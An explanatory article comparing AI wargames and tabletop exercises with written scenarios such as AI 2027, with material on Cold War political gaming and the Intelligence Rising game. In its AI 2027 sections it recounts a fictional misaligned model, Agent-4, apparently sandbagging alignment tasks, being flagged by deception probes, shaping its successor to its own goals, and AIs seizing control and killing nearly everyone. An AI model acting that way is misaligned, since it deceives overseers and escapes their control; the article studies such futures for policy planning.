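# Tabletop exercises and wargames compared with written scenarios of advanced AI

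## How a written scenario and a game each produce a future

Written scenarios and wargames are two ways of working out how the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might go. A written scenario is a detailed account of one possible future in which the authors decide what every actor does. A wargame is a simulation in which people make decisions for opposing actors, and the results shape what happens next. A wargame need not involve a war. In games about AI, people mostly play governments and AI companies, and sometimes the AI itself.

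Many of these games are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based simulations that usually last from two hours to a day. A facilitator runs the session, briefs the players and narrates events. Adjudication, the gamers' term for deciding what a player's action leads to, can work by a written rule, by dice or by the facilitator's judgment. A run is one complete playing of a game, and a branch is one of several paths events could take from the same starting point. The author of a written scenario usually describes one or two branches, while each run of a game follows whichever branch the players' choices lead to.

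Three terms recur in both kinds of work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at human level or better. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of this work comes from the worry that companies or governments racing to build superintelligence will end up with a misaligned one.

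### The story of AI 2027

The best-known written scenario of advanced AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which leads its competitors by a few months and uses its own models to speed up its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far less computing power. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, which narrows the gap between the companies. By March a successor writes code better than any human engineer. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies together make a year's worth of progress in algorithms each week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. OpenBrain's safety researchers collect signs of this but no proof, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo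 to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and politicians and generals come to rely on it. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty that hands control to a joint system, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds less capable models whose reasoning people can read. The President adds the competing American companies' computing power to the project. A superintelligence that does what its developers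 intended arrives in April 2028, and a treaty with China follows. Humans remain in control, though at first a small committee controls the AI.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. Its authors meant it as a prediction and endorsed neither ending as a plan. In July 2026 their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published its own proposal, which was to delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors' AGI forecasts have moved later since they published the scenario. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The group's later updates in 2026 moved its forecasts somewhat earlier again.

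### How the authors wrote it

The authors started from the present day and asked themselves "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times by their own account.

Lifland gave a fuller history in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Romeo Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging, which does not make the events they describe more likely. Lifland credits this rewriting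 with a very large part of the scenario's success.

The authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, which is different from choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gave an example. Suppose a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. A story built only from the most likely steps therefore has too few startling events, and Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still does.

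However, a detailed scenario has to commit to specifics that its authors may consider unlikely. A story about a misaligned AI has to give the AI particular goals, and the authors chose one hypothesis from several they had listed. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The broad features (the rough timing, whether the AI is misaligned, how far the government gets involved) were meant to be the authors' best guesses, but many of the specifics were not.

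Long written scenarios are also hard to change. Before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. Moving the whole story by a year would have taken a great deal of work, so the authors kept the original date. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

The parts of "AI 2027" do not all rest on the same kind of support. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but no trend line shows what the Chinese leadership will decide. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario against events and put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It found the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, in which Beijing nationalises Chinese AI research and pools it around DeepCent,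 looked more like a miss, because the group thought it would probably have heard if that had happened. The scenario's biggest numerical error concerned how much the public would care about AI. The group was assessing its own work over little more than a year, but both errors concern how people responded to AI, which a game leaves to its players.

The authors wrote the race ending first, then returned to the committee's decision and wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That branch went through several versions. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were too short to solve the alignment problem, but could not make one seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier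 in the published version than it should. The failed drafts mainly show what these authors found believable about governments. Someone with other views of the US and Chinese governments might have found an ending with a longer pause easy to write.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. It credits the exercises, along with background research, with making its authors far more concrete than people usually are in such discussions. Some people contributed in both ways. The writer of a LessWrong commentary on *AI 2027*, for example, had played the wargame version and also sent in notes on the draft. Because the exercises helped shape the story, an AI wargame that unfolds much as *AI 2027* does should not be counted as a separate finding, especially if the same group designed the game.

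### One decision under both methods

The difference between the methods is easiest to see at a single point in the story, such as when a company learns that its best model may be misaligned.

In *AI 2027*, two findings raise suspicion about Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, almost as if the unaltered model had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity, also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover that the work gives no reason for. Each finding has an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to the older Agent-3. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose America's lead.

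From here the authors choose what happens. They write a chief executive who pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise of extra safety training, closer monitoring and almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The evidence and the Chinese rival are the same in both, so two of the ten members decide the fate of humanity. In the first ending the leadership is too easily reassured, and in the second public anger and the members' own fears win out. Both motives are believable, but nobody had to defend either vote against an opponent who wanted to win, because the same small team wrote the safety researchers' plea, the executives' reply and Beijing's reaction.

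Now suppose a group plays the same situation. One player runs the company and aims to stay ahead. Others play the US president and the Chinese leadership, and perhaps one speaks for the AI. The facilitator takes the company's player aside, describes what the safety team has found, and asks for a decision in ten minutes. The player could freeze the model or keep using it, and could tell the president or nobody. If the game accepts free-form actions, which players invent instead of choosing from a list, the player might walk over to the Chinese team and suggest that both sides stop. The person playing China also has a goal and cannot tell whether the warning is genuine or a trick to gain time. That person might refuse, or accept and then cheat.

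If the company's player orders two weeks of retraining instead, the facilitator has to adjudicate the result, because no player controls whether the retraining works. A rule might tie the result to how much the company spent on safety earlier in the game. The facilitator might also set the chance of success at one in three and roll dice, or announce that the warning signs have gone without telling the player whether the fault has gone too. The other players then respond to what they have learned, and game time advances.

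A game also has authors, but they write less of the future. The designers and facilitator supply the opening situation, the behaviour of the technology and the consequences of each move, while the players make the decisions. In a run where retraining fails and the AI takes over, the players chose to retrain the AI, but the facilitator or a designer's rule determined that retraining would fail. Learning from the result requires knowing which events came from the players, the facilitator or the designers.

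A written scenario is a fixed text that includes its reasoning, and readers can check it against events month by month, as its authors have done. A game is over in an afternoon and leaves only notes and memories, but another group can start from the same position the following week and make different choices.

### Scenarios and political games before AI

Both methods took their modern form in the United States during the Cold War, when planners had to think about a war between nuclear powers, which nobody had fought. Herman Kahn did more than anyone to make the written scenario a tool of strategy. He was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and he wrote out step by step how a nuclear crisis might begin and where it might lead. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, describes scenarios as imagined sequences of events meant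 to draw attention to causes and decision points.

Other people at RAND were building games in the same years, and they disagreed about what a game was for. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of this work, describes two rival political-military wargames from the 1950s, one from the Mathematical Analytics Division and the other from the Social Sciences Division. The two divisions disputed whether international politics is a science open to quantitative prediction or an art better understood qualitatively.

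Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two members of the social science side, wrote in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* that their division had spent the previous five years developing a procedure for studying foreign affairs that they called political gaming. They valued it for teaching participants, for testing a strategy before it was tried in real life, and for finding problems that needed research. None of these uses requires the game to forecast what will happen.

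The method spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the organisers called RAND's pioneering work invaluable. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the MIT exercises, told the US Army War College in a 1959 lecture that some people still found it odd for grown men to play such games. But in *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) also noted that the military's advanced schools had begun to experiment with them. A 1960 game at MIT, Polex II, dealt with a serious diplomatic crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its organisers wanted to learn whether playing it would reveal political and military options for American policy. Scholars distinguished such games from the more structured Inter-Nation Simulation, which used imaginary countries and a good deal of arithmetic.

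By the mid-1960s, the people running the games were asking how far to trust them. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, reported on three RAND games about intense crises in Europe, set a few years ahead in 1966–1969. Players could escalate a confrontation to limited war, with or without nuclear weapons, or to general war. Their questions included how a game's structure affects players' decisions, and how the escalation of violence in a game compares with that in a real crisis.

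## Why a game might show what an author cannot

The best-known argument for games comes from Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who took part in crisis games with American officials in the early 1960s. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the argument from a 1987 essay. Schelling granted that games motivate people, help them memorise maps and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he wrote that none of this explains why a game could yield anything that ordinary analysis could not. He explained it with what he called an impossibility theorem, which states that a person, however hard they think, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

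A person logically cannot list the things that would never occur to them, because writing an item down means they have already thought of it. More thinking adds to the possibilities they have considered but does not reveal what is still missing. Other people can fill some of the gaps because they have different blind spots, and an opponent has a reason to look for those gaps.

*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) retells one of Schelling's examples. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can burn. The kerosene is a good example of something missing from a list, but a colleague reading a draft plan could also have pointed it out. By itself, the theorem is an argument for involving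 more people, as *AI 2027* did with its reviewers.

Schelling's own experience makes a stronger case. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), he said he had expected it to be easy to invent situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers of his first game set out to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, because they assumed the fighting would turn nuclear so fast that everything important would happen there. After many games, hardly anything had happened at the headquarters. The control team fed both sides false information to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked. If Schelling had written a scenario instead, he would probably have included the escalation, because he expected it.

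Schelling gave two reasons for the players' restraint. Senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in play, and they assumed that Soviet leaders were much the same. The second reason points to a weakness in the method, which gamers call mirror-imaging. Someone playing a foreign or unfamiliar actor may assume that it thinks the way the player does. The "Soviets" in these games were cautious largely because the Western officials who imagined them were cautious.

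A whole group can also share a blind spot, and ten players from one profession may overlook nearly the same things as one. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Perla and McGrady, two analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, ask what a game about the war in Iraq would have included. Designers would have thought of alliances, insurgents and the repair of public services. They would probably have left out anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because it conflicted so strongly with how they saw their own side. Perla and McGrady call this "the sanitary fantasy", and they think that even expert players of the enemy side are prone to it.

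### Facing an opponent instead of imagining one

Games differ more clearly from a well-reviewed manuscript in how people make the decisions. Parson, who studied environmental negotiations, noted that definitions of a game often require the outcome to come from decisions that people make separately, without knowing what the others are planning. He called the resulting problem strategic uncertainty. An analyst can often project how millions of buyers in a market will respond to a tax, but when the actors who matter are few and large, the result depends on what each expects the others to do. Parson's example was an American carbon tax, whose effects depend on how the oil-exporting countries respond. A race between two governments and a handful of AI companies has the same structure.

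Suppose two rival AI companies each have to decide whether to pause for a safety check. Each values a joint pause at 3, racing while the other pauses at 2, a race between both at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, then pausing is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is better only if *q* is above one half. The decision therefore depends on a guess about the rival, which is hard for an author writing both companies to portray because the author already knows what the rival will do.

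In a game, each team actually has to make that guess. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race in which every team commits to its actions for the turn before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, so a team that finds it was the only one to pause cannot go back and race instead.

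Players also have conflicting goals, and they pursue them in ways that a policy's designers did not plan for. Parson cites a 1990 simulation of a reform creating an internal market in Britain's National Health Service. The players who bought health care were short of money, so they pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. This showed that the new institutions would have to agree on measures of quality in advance. Unlike the jet fuel finding, this one was about incentives, and it came from players doing what their roles rewarded.

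Schelling told GBH about a similar case, in which American, British, French and German officials played a game to test an agreement that divided a crisis into set stages, with decisions fixed in advance for each. After two and a half days, they agreed that the procedure's main effect was to replace their argument about what to do next with the same argument about which stage they had reached. Someone writing a scenario about the agreement could easily have had the allies declare stage two on time, because that was the plan.

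The AI Futures Project makes a related claim in a footnote to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an essay that mainly defends written scenarios. It says its own tabletop exercise produces scenarios that are "roughly in equilibrium" because every participant follows the incentives of a role. Equilibrium here means that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

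Checking whether a story is in equilibrium is useful, but it does not always single out one story. In the example of the two companies, a race is an equilibrium because pausing alone would lower a company's payoff from 1 to 0. A joint pause is also an equilibrium because breaking it would lower a company's payoff from 3 to 2. An author could write either story and pass the check. A game adds some evidence about which of the two a particular group of people ends up in. One reader of the essay objected that real leaders often act from ego or whim. A player who conscientiously pursues the national interest may therefore act more sensibly than the leader they represent.

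Volko Ruhnke defends the use of human players in conflict simulations by arguing that people tend to be good simulators of people. This argument is strongest when the player represents a person whose situation they understand, and weaker when the player represents a misaligned AI, which may not think like a human.

To explain how playing differs from reading, Perla and McGrady distinguish the "presented narrative", which the designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which the players make. Readers can feel a character's dilemma but cannot act on it, while players have to act, explain themselves to the others in the room and bear the consequences. Perla and McGrady argue that this brings a game closer to lived experience than a novel or a film.

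Perla and McGrady's evidence from neuroscience is thin. In one experiment they cite, students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election. The experiment tested readers, not players, and Perla and McGrady admit that it "doesn't prove much". Their examples from practice are mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who later won the war in the Pacific, but a disaster agency's game in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

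The two narratives also need separate checks. In Dark Winter, a smallpox game from June 2001, former governors and other senior figures struggled with an outbreak while former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high. The players' desperation was real and may show how such people behave when an epidemic is out of control, but it is not evidence that smallpox would get out of control, because the designers built that into the game.

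### The odds against a single story

A written scenario also becomes less likely to come true with each uncertain step it adds. Suppose a story takes ten steps to reach its ending, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely on its own, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1%.

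Readers often find a story more probable when it has more detail, although an added detail can never raise its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations than a similar group gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture.

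Authors can make the same error. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario in great detail can lead its author to overestimate how likely it is, because people rate easily imagined events as more probable. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), planners who work from one scenario are also more prone to anchoring, in which their first estimate becomes the basis for every later one.

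A scenario's main claim can be likely even when the whole story is not. If five mutually exclusive stories each have an 11% chance, and all five end with a misaligned AI in control, that ending has at least a 55% chance. But readers may find it hard to tell the main claim from the incidental details. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario does not mark which parts its authors are confident about. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot.

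A single run of a game is open to the same objection. If a run depends on ten decisions, and each time the player does what 80% of players would have done, that path also had an 11% chance. Most runs are less probable than that, because somebody usually does something odd. Robert Levine raised a version of the objection in 1964, when he, Schelling and William Jones debated crisis games in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. He republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on the gaming blog A Horse of Peas. Levine feared, among other things, that playing out a plausible scenario would make it seem probable, and that people would cite the results as evidence when they had no evidential value (A Horse of Peas, 2007).

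Parson also worried that games are so vivid that players draw confident lessons from a tiny sample. He gave an example he called chilling, a US Air Force wargame whose director concluded that America could force the Soviet Union into concessions by using nuclear weapons selectively on military targets, without starting a general nuclear war.

### What repeating a game adds

Defenders of games can reply that a new group can play the same game again. The new players don't know how the first game went, whereas an author who rewrites a story remembers the first version.

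If an outcome has a chance *p* of appearing in each run of a game, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An outcome with a 5% chance per run has about a 19% chance of appearing at least once in four runs, and about an 89% chance in 43. These run counts match two real sets of AI games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of one RAND scenario, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

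Four runs are too few to rule out much. Even an outcome with a 50% chance in each run will be absent from all four runs one time in sixteen. Smith and colleagues put off judging which policies are best until they have enough runs of a single scenario to look for trends.

Repeating a game also gives a rough idea of how often something happens in it, which a set of written scenarios cannot do. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five scenarios. The office chose them to contrast with one another, so a crisis that occurred in two of the five would not therefore have a 40% probability. Five scenarios do protect a planner from fixing on one future, and they take less of other people's time than dozens of games.

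However, *p* is the probability within the game, which can differ greatly from the probability in the real world. It also depends on who is playing. In RAND's rival games of the 1950s, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts. If, for illustration, nuclear use had a 10% chance per run with one kind of player and no chance with the other, 43 runs with the first kind would almost certainly include it, while no number of runs with the second would. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same from run to run, and organisers who always invite similar people may get a steady result that reflects their choice of players more than the crisis.

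Runs of a game are never exact copies. Perla and McGrady consider a game with many players in one room hard to repeat and impossible to replicate in the way that a computer can run one simulation thousands of times. Stricter rules make the runs more alike but limit what players can explore. Shubik and Brewer (1971) described this tradeoff in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*. Critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, while games with rigid rules often left no room to explore a branch that the designers had not included. If a game accepts only moves from a list, its designers have to think of every move in advance, which is the problem that Schelling wanted opponents to solve.

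### Four types of policy game

How much repetition a game needs depends on what its organisers want to claim. In 2020, the game designer Elizabeth Bartels divided policy games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. For each type, the table adds an AI example and the kind of claim that a well-run game could support.

| Type | What the organisers want to learn | An AI example | A claim it can support |
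|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | How experts think a problem works and how it might develop | Officials and engineers work through a cyberattack by an AI that nobody controls | These experts consider these factors important, for these reasons |
| Alternative conditions | How a change in circumstances affects decisions | Some groups hear that the rival company is two months behind, others that it is a year behind | Players paused more often in one condition than in the other |
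| Innovation | Which new options exist | Teams look for a way to verify that a rival has paused | This option exists, and these opponents did not find a way around it |
| Evaluation | How participants' actions compare with a standard | Officials follow a draft emergency plan while observers note what they miss | This group met the standard, or failed to |

An innovation game can succeed in a single run. If one team thinks of a good way to verify a pause, it does not matter how improbable the events that led to it were. This is the use of games that Schelling's argument supports best. A single run of an evaluation game can also be informative if the plan fails, because it shows that the plan can fail, though a single success shows much less.

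Comparing conditions takes far more runs. Suppose that players pause in 30% of runs under one condition and in 60% under the other. With four runs of each, the organisers still have a 29% chance of seeing no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. Another weakness of system exploration is that experts may agree only because they have read the same things.

None of the four types supports a forecast. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, says they do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show researchers how and why an outcome came about. A designer writing in War on the Rocks says nobody should expect a game to credibly predict how a new weapon will perform.

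Parson came to similar conclusions in a 1996 book chapter that RAND cites as a reason for using games on AGI. According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), he thought games were mostly unsuitable as experiments, because nobody can control or repeat them well enough, and he doubted that they could teach decision-makers the essence of a complex problem. He thought they were most valuable for prompting new ideas, provided that players could challenge the game's design in a critical debriefing afterwards. In his paper on environmental problems, he went further and argued that a game gives more useful insight into what rivals might do than "mere speculation, even by the same group of people". He supported this with examples but reported no direct comparison. Later researchers have tested whether role-play predicts real decisions.

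Many AI games fall outside Bartels's scheme because their main purpose is teaching, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues say of their own. Organisers can still learn from such games, but they did not design them to answer a research question. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks), Bartels advised sponsors to decide early what they want to know. She wrote that a broad question usually produces topics for further analysis, while a focused one more often produces a specific hypothesis.

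### What a writer can do that a player cannot

Written scenarios allow more time for thought than games do. An author can spend a week on one decision, look up the facts, and show the draft to a specialist, while players have only minutes. Perla and McGrady point out that a facilitator can speed up the game's calendar but not the players' thinking. Critics can also dispute a single sentence of a written scenario, but few games leave a record good enough for that.

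The AI Futures Project proposes testing AI policies through "scenario scrutiny." A policy's advocate tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. Its essay applies this test to the proposal that governments retrain workers who lose their jobs to AGI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Once AI can do all knowledge work, office workers might move into manual jobs, but the automated researchers would then work on robotics, and those jobs could disappear too. Working this out requires some economics and a story that covers several years, and a player managing a crisis would probably never get that far.

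The essay treats legal liability similarly. Many people propose making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The AI Futures Project places this policy in the middle of *AI 2027*, at OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4, where the threat of lawsuits hardly matters. A supporter of liability could answer that the policy addresses other dangers, such as criminal misuse, or that the story is implausible. Either reply would be welcome, according to the essay, because the two sides would then be arguing about particular events.

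An author can also go back and revise earlier events. While drafting a later scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme to develop them earlier in the story, and changed its view of what governments should do first. Players who reach the same point cannot go back and start that work sooner. Their failure is informative in another way, since real governments may also forget to prepare.

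The AI Futures Project treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum standard. A policy that fails in every scenario its supporters can write is probably flawed, but one good scenario does not show that a policy is good. The group also admits that authors can gain confidence from writing a detailed scenario while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. It recommends outside reviewers and many scenarios with different starting points.

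Even so, the person testing the policy usually wants it to pass and also writes the opponents' moves. The essay suggests asking "what if?" to expose hopeful assumptions: what if alignment is much harder than expected, what if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, what if China has time to build its own chip industry? These are good questions, but the essay's writers had already thought of all of them, and a player whose job is to break the agreement may try something else.

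## Facilitators' records of repeated games: Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI, and a game usually ends when somebody builds a system powerful enough to transform society. Three of its designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. They and Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated the games, wrote up what kept happening. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the total at nearly 200 hours of play.

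That is enough repetition to reveal habits that a single session would not. However, the record is largely the memories of three people who also wrote the rules, so it is harder to separate the players' choices from the designers'.

### From free play to a rulebook

The game began in 2017, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Avin visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that year and joined a three-person role-play about AI that ended badly. For the next two years, Avin and a few colleagues ran the game as free play. People chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the results. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of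 happening. This rule is a simple way to include enough surprises in an imagined future, which Lifland found hard to do in writing.

After more than 30 such games, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) that free play had covered many futures but made patterns hard to find. Results also depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked. So the designers fixed the cast of actors and added dice and a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances must come before others. They built the first full tabletop version at a workshop in 2019 and moved it online when the pandemic began. All 43 games in the later study used the online version's core rules, although in some the players sat in one room with laptops and phones.

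### The rules

A game usually has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and the other two play companies, one American (such as Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (such as Tencent or Baidu). Each turn stands for two years and takes about half an hour. With introductions and a closing discussion, a game lasts four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work".

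Every team has a score for each of four resources: hard power (military force), soft power (influence over other actors, the public and legislation), cyber power (the ability to hack and to resist hacking) and budget. Teams also have an "AI talent" score, which covers researchers, data and computing power.

In each turn a team makes two kinds of decision:

- It takes two policy actions, which are free-form. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that explains the rules to players, at least one of the two must be public. The designers set the limit of two so that teams would have to ration their attention.
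- It assigns all its talent to research or to products, openly or in secret.

Once every team has committed, the facilitator resolves everything, announces the public results and tells each team privately how its secret moves went.

The technology tree has two lanes with four levels each, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Reaching a level unlocks rewards. The first language level, for example, offers a general language model (one more point of talent), a text-completion product (one more point of budget) and automated propaganda (one more point of soft power). New applications also bring "concerns", the game's word for harmful side effects, which lower global stability unless a team deals with them.

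Level four leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together could do similar work.

A team wins if it safely develops either form, or if one of its four resource scores rises three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, reaches 0, or if somebody develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The facilitator usually decides whether the measures were sufficient with a final dice roll, and safety research earlier in the game improves the odds.

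Teams often reach radically transformative AI together on the last turn, and then each rolls separately for safety. Each additional deployment lowers the chance of a good ending, because a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad one. If every system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending falls from 80% when one team deploys to 0.8³, or about 51%, when three do.

### One turn worked through

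The following turn is invented, including all its numbers. It is the second turn, Alphabet leads in research, and China leads in cyber power.

The teams negotiate first. Alphabet offers to share its safety research if the US government pays for part of it. China proposes a ban on autonomous weapons. Then everyone commits:

- Alphabet publicly opens a safety institute and quietly offers Tencent's best researchers more money. It puts four points of talent, in secret, on the next level of the language lane, and two on safety.
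- The United States publicly restricts chip exports to China and secretly starts watching Alphabet.
- China publicly repeats its proposal for a weapons ban and secretly commits three points of cyber power to stealing Alphabet's research.
- Tencent publicly opens a laboratory in Europe, secretly agrees to share its results with Beijing, and puts its talent on a product that automates office work.

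The facilitator rolls one six-sided die for each point a team has committed. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, which requires a 5 or 6. If a single success is enough, Alphabet's language research succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, and its safety research with probability 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%.

China rolls three dice for its theft, which gives it about a 70% chance of at least one success. But the facilitator may decide that Alphabet's defences are good and require two successes, which cuts the chance to about 26%. The facilitator makes this judgment in a few seconds, and it changes the odds even though the players have done nothing differently.

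Suppose that the language research and the theft succeed, and the safety research fails. The facilitator tells only Alphabet that it has reached the second level, and only China that it now has Alphabet's results. Tencent's product adds a point to its budget and creates a concern about unemployment, so global stability drops from 6 to 5. The American team hears about the layoffs and about anger in Beijing over chips, but nobody tells it that China has caught up. Two years have now passed in the game, and the facilitator also rolls for the American presidential election, which falls every second turn.

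### How the facilitators compiled their record

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. The form covered the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, and the prominence of each of eleven themes, such as espionage or military threats. The facilitators completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

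Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to refresh their memory. The group agreed on three questions: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Each facilitator listed answers alone, and Saeri put them on virtual sticky notes. The three facilitators then sorted the notes into clusters, named the clusters and added observations as they talked. The question about recurring storylines produced twelve clusters.

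The three facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, so that the first person to speak wouldn't set the agenda. Their accounts were still not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years and ten of the 43 games had more than one of them in charge. They acknowledge this, and also that they are similar in age, gender and academic background. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

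The players were not a representative sample of the people who would make these decisions either. In 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Eight were fully remote, and none of the others was in China.

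The study also combines online and in-person games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people in the same room were more attentive and inventive, but they did not think this directly changed the stories. Gruetzemacher was more critical of the online games when talking to Axios, saying that players tended to lose interest or answer emails. The team finds the board game's results more instructive.

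### What kept happening

For most patterns, the study describes frequency in words rather than giving a count. The table lists these descriptions and groups the patterns by their main source, as judged from the rules.

| What happened | How often, in the facilitators' words | Where it mainly came from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole model weights or research secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" | Players, using cyber scores and secret moves |
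| At least one team championed AI safety | "almost every game" | Players |
| States raced each other through their companies | "most games" | Players and rules together |
| The runner-up attacked the leader | "quite a few games" | Players, though a rival's success could end the game |
| States competed directly, often after nationalising companies | "a large minority of games" | Players, with extra obstacles for the United States |
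| China seized Taiwan's main chip factories over computing power | "around a third of the most recent games" | Players chose it, and the facilitator decided its effects |
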